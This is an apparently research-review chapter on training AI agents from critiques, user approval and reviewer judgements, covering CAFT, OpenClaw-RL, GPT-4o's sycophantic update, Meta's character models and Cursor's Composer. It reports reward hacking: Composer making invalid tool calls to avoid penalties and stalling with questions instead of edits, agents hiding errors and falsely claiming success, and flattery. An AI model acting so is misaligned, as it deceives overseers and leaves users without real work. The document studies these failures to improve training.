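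In live use, an agent normally makes one attempt at each request, so a score of −1 makes every word of that turn less likely in future, including the correct command syntax and the accurate summary at the end. The training algorithm would need many more scored attempts, including some in which the agent happened to open the file, to identify the real mistake. Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of a comment they preserve, from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to one number.

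### Teaching an agent to explain its mistakes

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, keep the whole critique. Their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), works as follows:

1. An agent attempts each training task 16 times. In one set of tasks it serves customers of an airline or an online shop under a written policy. In the other, called WebShop, it has to buy a product that fits a request.
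2. A reviewer reads each turn and marks the action as right or wrong.
3. For each wrong action, the reviewer writes one sentence about what was wrong, followed by the exact action the agent should have taken.
4. The researchers turn the marked turns into training examples and fine-tune the agent on them.

The reviewer was a language model, Gemma 4 31B. No person wrote any of the critiques.

If *h<sub>t</sub>* is the conversation up to turn *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's action, the training pair consists of a context *q<sub>t</sub>* and the text *y<sub>t</sub>* that the agent learns to produce:

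$$(q_t,\,y_t)=\begin{cases}(h_t,\;\,a_t) & \text{if the action was right}\\[2pt](h_t\circ a_t\circ\rho,\;\,c_t\circ\tilde a_t) & \text{if it was wrong}\end{cases}$$

The circle denotes joining pieces of text. The agent learns to repeat correct actions. An incorrect action stays in the agent's context, followed by *ρ*, a fixed message that a coach has flagged the agent's last action. The agent then learns to write the critique *c<sub>t</sub>* and the corrected action *ã<sub>t</sub>*.

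For example, a customer asks to move a flight, and the agent changes the booking without first getting her agreement to the price, as the policy requires. The agent learns to answer the coach's message with something like "I changed the booking before the customer had agreed to the price", and then to ask her whether she agrees. The reviewer writes the critique in the first person so that the agent can learn it as its own words.

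Correct turns count a tenth as much as wrong ones in training. When Zeng and colleagues raised this to a half, success fell by 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points. When they left correct turns out, success fell by 7.1 points for the one agent they tested. After training, the agent doesn't see the coach's message and nobody asks it to criticise itself, so any improvement has to show up in its ordinary actions.

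### What the critiques added

The table gives success rates in percent on tasks the agents had not trained on. For "Corrected actions", the researchers deleted the mistake and trained the agent only on the reviewer's correction. In the last column, the agent learned by copying complete runs of the reviewer model.

| Tasks and agent | Untrained | Corrected actions | Critiques only | CAFT (both) | Copied runs |
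|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 50.4 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 | – |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 53.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 19.1 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 16.4 |
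| Shopping, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.0 | – |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 58.9 | 15.0 |

CAFT beat training on corrected actions in all eight cases, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The gains ranged from 1.4 to 27.3 points, and the average without the largest was 5.6. Customer service had only 60 test tasks, so a gain of two or three points there could be luck, but luck is less likely to explain gains in all eight cases.

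The agents seem to have learned more from the critiques than from the corrections. Zeng and colleagues also trained agents on corrections with the mistake left in view, and these agents did worse than those trained only on critiques in every case, by 5.0 points on average. Adding the correction to the critique improved results by about two more points.

That comparison may not be quite clean. The paper's appendix describes the critique as the reviewer's whole analysis, which includes the corrected action. Zeng and colleagues state that the critique-only agents never trained on the correction, so the researchers presumably removed it, but the appendix doesn't describe that step. The length of the critiques may also explain some of the gain. The training loss adds up over words, so a wrong turn adds more to the total when its target includes a critique as well as a short action. This shifts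 the balance between right and wrong turns, which clearly affects the results. Training on false critiques of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from that shift.

In customer service, copying a stronger model's runs did better than CAFT for two of the three smaller agents. For those two, an even mix of copied runs and CAFT examples did better still, at 53.7% and 60.1%. In the shop, agents trained on copied runs learned to search for products as the stronger model did, but they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. A critique of the agent's own run avoids this problem because it is about situations the agent gets into.

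Zeng and colleagues also let the reviewer correct agents during the test. In the shop, it found fewer mistakes in the CAFT agents than in the untrained ones, yet the CAFT agents succeeded less often with its help (68% to 75%, compared with 80% to 81%). The researchers think training removed the errors the reviewer could catch and left the ones it couldn't. If they are right, it is weak evidence of an agent's reliability when a reviewer finds fewer mistakes after training.

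### A reviewer who knows the answer

In customer service, the reviewer had *privileged information*, meaning facts the agent didn't have: the reference solution, the grading criteria and a hidden description of what the customer wanted. Zeng and colleagues took this information away, had the same model review the same runs again, and retrained the three smaller agents. Success fell by 7.5 points on average. When they instead kept the privileged information but replaced the reviewer's detailed instructions with two bare questions, success fell by only 2.7 points.

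| Agent | Untrained | Corrected actions, informed reviewer | CAFT, uninformed reviewer | CAFT, informed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 44.7 | 52.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

An uninformed reviewer still produced about half of the improvement, probably because it could read the company's policy and notice when the agent broke it. But for two of the three agents, its critiques helped less than an informed reviewer's corrections without explanations, so the reviewer's knowledge mattered at least as much as its explanations.

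This result is a warning for anyone who plans to hire people to write critiques, because a person reviewing a fix for a new bug has no reference solution. If she can't tell whether the fix is right, better guidelines probably won't help much. The result matches what Yen and colleagues found when models used critiques to revise their work without any training.

A critic's expertise can make up for some missing information. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 comment every few steps on the work of a much weaker coding agent, without showing Claude the solution. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.8% to 26.8%, even though another language model judged Claude's comments both correct and specific only 67% of the time. A senior engineer reviewing a weak agent might be equally useful, but her advantage would shrink as agents improved.

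Developers can also supply the information by showing reviewers the reference solution where one exists, running extra tests first, or waiting until the consequences are known. But an informed reviewer may blame the agent for not knowing something it had no way to find out. If she writes "You should have bought the blue one" when the request never mentioned a color, the agent can only learn to guess. For the shopping tasks, Zeng and colleagues told the reviewer to justify each critique from what the agent could see on the screen. *OpenClaw-RL* took a similar precaution in some mathematics experiments by giving the model that wrote the hints the answer but instructing it not to reveal it. Human reviewers would need similar instructions.

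### Hints from a user's next message

*OpenClaw-RL* tries to train an agent on comments made while it is in use. It is named after OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. After each turn, a second model reads the agent's reply and what came next, either a user's message or a tool's output, and scores the reply +1, 0 or −1. If the next message contains a usable correction, the second model also writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Open the configuration file before editing it."

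The system then adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the same model would have been to choose each word of its reply. The table shows an example for the choice of a first action, using invented probabilities.

| Possible action | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Difference in logarithms | Limited to ±1 | Weighted by original probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
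| Edit the file | 60% | 5% | −2.48 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| List the folder | 20% | 10% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Read the file | 10% | 80% | +2.08 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| Ask the user | 10% | 5% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.07 |

Training makes actions with a positive number more likely and those with a negative number less likely. A score of −1 would discourage editing but would not favor reading the file over asking the user. The hint favors reading the file, even though the agent never tried it. The limit of 1 in either direction stops a single odd hint from changing the model too much. The researchers train on scores and hints together because many messages contain no correction.

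No real user talked to the agent in the experiments, although the paper's subtitle describes training any agent "simply by talking". A language model, Qwen3-32B, played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who used the agent for tasks based on grade-school mathematics problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, which meant no bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens (units of text about as long as a short word), and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". The simulated users didn't state these preferences in their opening message, and the researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent satisfied them unprompted three times in a row.

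When all three users shared one model, this took 10.3 sessions on average with scores and hints together, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems that stored preferences in memory took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions. When each user had a separate model, training took 15.0 sessions and both memory systems took 15.1, so for a single user, training had no real advantage over a written note that the user could read and delete.

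The slow progress with hints alone is surprising if sentences carry much more information than scores. One reason is that usable hints are rarer. Another may be that a score can convey a preference as simple as "no bold text". In an earlier version of the experiment, described in The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, hints alone lagged far behind the combined method after eight training steps, but after 16 steps they had nearly reached the combined method's eight-step score.

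Real users would be harder to learn from than the simulated student, who asked for a revision whenever the homework looked machine-written. In *WildReward* (2026), a language model classified 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations and labeled only 1% positive. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The scoring instructions in *OpenClaw-RL* also treat thanks, or moving on to something else, as signs of success, which would reward an agent for the polite goodbyes that ruined Kongsilp's shopping agents.

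In long runs, a complaint about a much earlier action wrongly counts against the agent's latest reply, because the scoring model sees only that reply and the message after it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a related method and tests it on real conversations, but only with chat models.

### Experiments with human annotators

This line of research began with human comments. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired annotators to read summaries of Reddit posts and describe the most important flaw in each. A language model wrote five revisions of each summary, and the researchers had a model pick the one that best followed the comment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revisions. The fine-tuning data did not include the comments, whereas a CAFT agent learns to write the critique itself.

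Human judges preferred summaries by a model trained on 5,000 comments to good human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% for a model trained on human-written summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the original, uncorrected summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the comments may not have been better training material than the human-written summaries. The best result, 50.8%, came from combining comments with human comparisons. The model trained on comments wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the comparisons chose one.

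Scheurer and colleagues also found that the results depended on who wrote the comments. In their earlier work, training on 100 comments of their own was enough to outperform an existing model, but training on 100 comments from hired annotators was not. They think much of the difference arose because their own comments often stated what the revised summary should contain.

The closest recent evidence is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Four annotators read pairs of long answers to questions about a document, such as a news article or a set of reviews. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, optionally added a comment, and chose the better answer. The model that had written the answers then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produced a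 training pair in which the revised version of the answer was preferred to the previous one. The 277 answers yielded 1,303 pairs.

People then compared answers from the trained models. The ratings below use the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Which of two answers was better | 1465 |
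| Only the first rewritten passage | 1525 |
| Original against fully rewritten answer | 1612 |
| Every rewriting step | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and ordinary comparisons implies that people would prefer the span-trained model's answer about 73% of the time. The evidence is thin, with only 263 human comparisons across all the models and a confidence interval that runs from barely above 50% to about 81%. The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, so the benefit came mainly from rewriting the answers rather than dividing the changes into steps.

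Annotators who marked passages needed 455 seconds for a pair of answers, only 9% longer than for a simple comparison, because they spent most of their time reading. At that pace, all 277 answers would take about 18 hours, roughly the time needed for a single OSWorld-Pro run.

The annotators almost never highlighted exactly the same passages for the same reasons, yet training on their marks worked. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the marks were incomplete rather than contradictory, since nobody had to highlight every flaw. Training could also work for agents when reviewers mark different steps, but their disagreements may involve more than taste. A model can rewrite a sentence someone dislikes without changing the rest of the answer, while if two reviewers blame different steps for a failed trip booking, at least one of them may be wrong about the cause.

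### Human critiques of long runs

No study described here trains agents on a large collection of critiques that people wrote about long runs. CAFT and *Steer, Don't Solve* used critiques by language models. In the studies where people wrote the critiques, they critiqued summaries and single answers. For *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues had people read agents' runs and assess an LLM judge's critiques of them. Zeng and colleagues suggest training on users' feedback as future work. Even with a language model as reviewer, CAFT has been tried only on fairly short runs, of at most 30 actions in the shop and 40 turns in customer service. The runs in *LongRCA Bench* are several times as long.

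Some of the material already exists. The students who worked on *LongRCA Bench* explained in writing why more than a thousand runs had failed, though only for one step per run. A direct test would also be practical. CAFT's shopping experiment used 100 training tasks, or 1,600 runs for each agent, which people could review in about 800 hours at half an hour a run. Only half of the reviewers would see the correct product. Comparing agents trained on each group's critiques, and on Gemma's critiques of the same runs, would show whether people write better critiques than a language model and how much they need to know to do so.

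## User approval as a reward

Users of chatbots and coding agents constantly give free feedback on a model's work when they click a thumbs-up, accept a suggested edit or move on to the next request. Developers who train on these signals avoid the hundreds of hours that written critiques would take. But such training favours whatever earns approval. In the best-documented case of this problem, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to a chat model within days.

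### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

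OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company believes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the update as a whole weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI blames the thumbs data only in part. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" is that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the sycophancy. A shorter account from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also mentions thumbs data as a normal part of training, so the update may have changed how much approval counted rather than whether it counted.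 Neither account includes an experiment that separates the causes.

The checks before release mostly favoured the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which give a new version to a random group of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. But the A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was partly evaluating the model on the same signal it had just used to train it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

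### How flattery wins in a sum of two rewards

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer for quality and for approval, and adds the two scores with a weight *w* on approval:

$$\text{total}=\text{quality}+w\times\text{approval}$$

Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the reward is quality plus *w* times approval, the flattering answer earns the higher reward when 0.6 + 0.8*w* > 0.8 + 0.5*w*, or when *w* is greater than two thirds. At that threshold, approval has only 40% of the total weight, so the flattering answer can earn more even when quality is weighted more heavily than approval.

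What matters is the ratio of the two weights, and a developer can change that ratio from either side:

| Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | **1.05** | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0 | **0.56** | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.81 | **0.82** |
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | **1.40** |

Adding approval at a weight of 0.5 doesn't by itself make the flattering answer score higher, and neither does cutting the weight on quality to 0.7, but the two changes together do. A team that tested each change separately would have approved both. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the example only shows that OpenAI's explanation is possible.

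A weight that is safe at the start of training can also become unsafe later. If the model gets better at flattery and its flattering answers score 0.95 on approval, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.44, and a weight of 0.5 becomes too high.

### What Meta found in users' signals

Meta ran into similar problems with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. Like GPT-4o, the model is a chat model, not an agent. Its main reward came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. The team also trained models to predict what real users would do, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes.

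In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation agreed closely with the annotators' reward model and rose with each successive version of the chat model. The team still judged the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because it had found four biases in them.

One bias comes from when users click thumbs-up. They often leave a clarifying question unrated and approve the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor scores a long answer above a useful question. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained on those clicks learns to flatter, which Nie and colleagues liken to the ChatGPT case. Kongsilp's shopping agents, which learned from polite goodbyes, failed in much the same way.

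The other two biases come from the reply's context. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. The predictor also relies on the user's mood in earlier turns, so it may score a dull reply in a cheerful conversation above a good reply in a tense one.

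Nie and colleagues therefore kept the two signals only for ranking replies. One or more models write several replies to the same message, the scoring models pick the best, and the next version of the chat model is trained to imitate the chosen replies. The biases still affect which reply is picked, but only among replies that existing models already write. Reinforcement learning generates and scores replies over many rounds, so it can push a model toward replies that no earlier model would have written. Ranking is slower and safer, though a bias could still build up over many versions.

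### Cursor's models and their users' edits

Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's 2025 trial used, trains its own models on how users respond to them. All the figures here come from the company.

The simpler case is Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab isn't an agent, since it offers one edit at a time, but its reward is unusually easy to follow. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

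$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward used in practice also accounts for the size of the edit and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

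The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Almost all of the increase in the acceptance rate could come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. For example, if users had been accepting 25 of every 100 suggestions and the new model withheld 21 of the ones they would have rejected, they would accept 25 of 79, or 31.6%, a rate 27% higher than before. Cursor wanted fewer distractions, so this is a success, but it isn't evidence that the suggestions themselves got better.

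Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the results in March 2026. The cycle runs as follows:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Its software turns their responses into rewards.
3. Cursor updates the model's weights and runs the new version on its own benchmarks to catch anything that has got worse.
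4. If the results are good, users get the new version, and the cycle starts again.

One round takes about five hours. The post doesn't list every user response that counts. A reply on Cursor's forum, under the feature request *Train on anonymized “successful user-correction” events*, mentions accepted and rejected work, users' follow-up behaviour and explicit feedback. However, a forum reply is weak evidence of how a company trains its models.

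In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to the reward the model was trained on, as with GPT-4o.

Composer also learned two ways of earning reward without doing better work. The first arose because Cursor had been discarding every example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't bring a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

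The second loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Under Tab's simplified formula, for example, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, while a question earns 0. Tab is right to do nothing in such a case because the developer just keeps typing, but a developer who has asked an agent for a change still needs it. Asking more questions never made editing worthwhile for Composer, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

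Meta's signals had the opposite fault and discouraged clarifying questions. So whether an agent asks too many or too few questions can depend on what its developers happen to count.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of training than in simulations, but also harder to get away with, because real users need the work done. They describe each hack as a bug report, and add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition. That is true, but the reward may not capture what users want. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it, and it was Cursor's monitoring that caught the fall in edits. An agent can also win approval for work containing errors that reviewers cannot see.

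Training signals other than human feedback can also have loopholes. Cursor warned that a later model, Composer 2.5, was more prone to reward hacking because it was trained on synthetic coding tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

### Why a good measure can be a bad target

User approval is a useful measure as long as it depends mainly on quality. Training a model on approval weakens that dependence, because training reinforces whatever raises approval most easily, even if quality doesn't improve.

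A hypothetical agent receives 100 requests, 70 easy and 30 hard. If it attempts all of them, users keep 65 of the easy edits and 15 of the hard ones, or 80%. If it learns to answer the hard requests with questions, users keep 65 of 70 edits, or 93%. The share of edits kept rises by 13 points, but users have 15 fewer edits they can use. The share would still be a fair way to compare two agents that attempt every request, but it stops being fair once training rewards an agent for raising it.

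The standard experiment on this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. Scores from both the large and small reward models rose at first, but with more optimisation the large model's score began to fall while the smaller model's kept rising, an effect called over-optimisation.

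Meta's twelfth version shows the same pattern in a product with real users. On conversations from those users, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for a typical successful version. Yet a seven-day A/B test found almost no change in how many people engaged with the characters and a 2.9% fall in how much they engaged. The previous version had raised these measures by 4.5% and 18.2%. Internal testing had given a warning before release, as the reward model preferred the new version in only 43.7% of comparisons on those conversations. The main reward came from trained annotators, so careful labelling evidently doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

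Reward models also go out of date. One that Meta trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in that month's live chats 60.8% of the time. By December, the chat model and its users' conversations had changed, and the reward model's accuracy on live chats was 51.3%, barely better than chance. Its scores would have given further training almost no information about which responses annotators preferred. A model retrained with the December data reached 66.9%.

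Random disagreement between annotators did much less harm. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each comparison, then trained one reward model only on unanimous verdicts and another on the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator. On comparisons where everyone agreed, the models were 70.9% and 71.0% accurate, respectively. Thumbs-up clicks on friendly goodbyes, however, all err in the same direction, so collecting more of them only reinforces the bias.

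This is why several teams use approval to compare agents without training on it. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) evaluates agent designs by combining users' satisfaction ratings with a model's predictions of them. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor tests changes to the software around its models. Cursor tracks how much of an agent's code remains in the user's project after fixed intervals, a proxy similar to the code survival measured on OpenHands. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising the agent's context made a negligible difference, so Cursor dropped the idea. That model had not been trained to get its code kept, so the measure was probably as informative as before.

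Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says that Cursor looks for several signals to move together and avoids optimising any single one. This makes it harder for one distorted signal to decide the result. But a company that tests many versions and always releases the best-scoring one is still optimising for the score, though more slowly.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

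After its failed version, Meta limited how far each round of training could go. If the reward model scores the new version higher more than 65% of the time, the team treats that as a sign of over-optimisation, and it aims for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the team based the limit largely on one failure and changed other things too, such as the annotation guidelines that had let the model overuse emojis. A week of higher engagement also doesn't show that people were better off, since a flattering character might well produce the same increase.

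There is better evidence for using fresh data. Meta trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, one on recent conversations and one on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, users engaged 10.6% more deeply with the copy trained on recent conversations. Cursor's five-hour cycle similarly lets the company train each version almost entirely on responses to that version. Meta's result agrees with a 2017 experiment on Pong by Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent learned unintended behavior because its reward model was trained only on early play. However, frequent updates can't correct a bias in the users' own reactions. If users like flattery, each new batch of data will contain the same preference.

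Developers can also repair the reward when they find a loophole, as Cursor did twice, though it published no figures on how well the repairs worked. Sometimes the reward isn't the only source of the problem. Meta tried to stop its model from overusing emojis by deleting them from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team then began cleaning up the training conversations as well.

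OpenAI's main remedies are checks that don't depend on users' approval. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. The April case gives some reason to expect this to help, since the expert testers noticed a change that didn't show up in the numbers. But they could say only that something felt off, and OpenAI reported no results from the new checks. Meta's failed version also supports this approach, because the team could have used the reward model's low score on internal conversations to spot the problem before any user saw the model.

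Companies can also wait before counting a response as approval. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and Cursor already records whether code is still there after a set time. Jackson and colleagues expect users of longer-running agents to respond less often but more clearly, since they will be judging a finished result. Waiting gives users time to find hidden faults, so a developer who accepts a voucher fix on Monday might still reject it on Friday. But it also slows training. Composer now gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a company that waited a week for each response would be training on the behaviour of a model it had already replaced many times.

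## When reviewers see only part of what the agent did

A developer who accepts a voucher fix on Monday and rejects it on Friday has usually learned something new in between. On Monday she may have seen only the agent's final report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically what happens when developers train an agent on judgements like Monday's. The agent has access to everything that happened in the run, but the reviewer sees only part of it, so training rewards the agent for how good that part looks.

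### What the reviewer's score measures

Let *s* be a complete run, *G(s)* its true value to the reviewer and *O(s)* the part she sees. Many runs can look the same to her, so she has to guess which one took place. Let *B(s′ | O(s))* be the probability she gives to run *s′* after seeing *O(s)*. Lang and colleagues assume that she scores the run at its expected value under those beliefs:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

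She then chooses between runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected values in place of the true ones. Given enough comparisons, an ordinary reward model learns *G*<sub>obs</sub>. Training therefore favours the agent with the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub>, written *J*<sub>obs</sub>, over the one with the highest average true value, *J*. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic model of reviewers, since real people also make mistakes unrelated to their partial view.

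They define two ways the resulting agent can go wrong compared with the best possible agent. In *deceptive inflation*, reviewers overestimate the resulting agent's runs by more on average, and it earns a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Their example is an agent that installs software and suppresses the error messages. A log without errors looks better than a log with one, even if the installation failed both times. In *overjustification*, reviewers underestimate the resulting agent's runs by less, but the runs are worth less. For example, an agent whose successful installations leave no trace in the log may turn on detailed logging that the user would rather not read, because otherwise the reviewer doubts that it did anything.

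Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where the run fully determines what the reviewer sees. If training on her judgements selects an agent that is not truly the best, and the best agent would have scored lower, the selected agent must show at least one of these faults. An agent can meet either definition without intending to.

### A reviewer who reads only the final report

Suppose a finished task is worth 1. A half-finished task is worth 0.5 if the agent reports it honestly, because someone else can take over. A false claim of success is worth 0, because the user relies on work that nobody did. Out of every 100 tasks, the agent finishes 60 and half-finishes 40. Before training, it reports 25 of those 40 honestly and claims success on the other 15, so 60 of its 75 claims of success (80%) are true. A reviewer who knows this rate but sees only the report scores each claim of success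 at 0.8 and each honest report of half-finished work at 0.5.

| Reports on the 40 half-finished tasks | Reviewer's average score (*J*<sub>obs</sub>) | Average true value (*J*) |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 25 honest, 15 false (before training) | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| All false | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A false claim scores 0.3 higher than an honest report of the same work, so training pushes the agent towards the behaviour in the bottom row. The fully honest agent is the most useful of the three but gets the lowest score.

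The reviewer's beliefs were exactly right before training began. If she later notices that only 60% of claims are now true, she will score them at 0.6, still above 0.5, so false claims will still raise the agent's score. Lang and colleagues show that *J*<sub>obs</sub> would equal *J* if the reviewer knew exactly how each version of the agent behaves, a case they describe as unrealistic. She would then score the honest agent's claims at 1, giving it an average of 0.80.

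The example also allows for overjustification. The reviewer scores a genuine success at 0.8, although it is worth 1. If the agent could prove its success with documentation that reduced the true value by 0.1 by wasting the user's time, the score would rise to 0.9 while the true value fell to 0.9.

Suppose the reviewer also opens the output file, and this check catches half of all false claims and never flags a true one. Of 100 claims, the 80 true ones and 10 of the 20 false ones pass, so a passing claim is worth 80/90, or 0.89. A false claim passes only half the time and earns 0.44 on average, so honesty now earns more.

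| False claims caught | Score for a claim that passes | Average score for a false claim | Score for an honest report of half-finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

At first, the check has to catch only about 43% of false claims. But once the agent stops making them, the reviewer learns to trust every claim that passes and scores it at 1. If the check catches only half of false claims, a false claim would then earn 0.5 on average, the same as honesty, so the check must catch more than half to keep the agent honest. This also assumes the agent can't learn which false claims will pass. If the check always misses the same kind of fault, a false claim of that kind earns the full 0.89.

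A developer who can't check that often can punish false claims more heavily. Suppose she audits a share *a* of claims, trusts the rest completely, and deducts a penalty *P* for each false claim she finds. A false claim then earns (1 − *a*) − *aP* on average, which is less than 0.5 when *a* is greater than 0.5/(1 + *P*). With a penalty of 4, she needs to audit just over 10% of claims, or about 19% if she misses nearly half of the faults in the work she audits.

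### When feedback reveals the true value

Ordinary training treats the reviewer as if she had seen the whole run. Lang and colleagues asked whether a developer could do better by modelling what the reviewer believed. Even a developer who knows those beliefs exactly may not be able to. In the example without a check, the scores reveal only an average:

$$0.8\,G(\text{true claim})+0.2\,G(\text{false claim})=0.8$$

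Values of 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one satisfy this equation, but so do values of 0.75 for a true claim and 1 for a false one. An agent trained on the second pair would prefer false claims to finished work, and more feedback of the same kind can't rule that pair out. Lang and colleagues call what the feedback leaves undetermined the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to *G* that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce and that averages to zero under the reviewer's beliefs, whatever she sees. The feedback determines *G*, up to a constant that doesn't affect training, if and only if zero is the only such change.

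The imperfect check removes the ambiguity in this example. A claim that fails is certainly false, so the developer can tell from its score that a false claim has a value of 0. The developer can then use the score of 0.89 for a claim that passes to work out that a true claim has a value of 1. Partial evidence can be enough if the developer knows how the reviewer interprets it.

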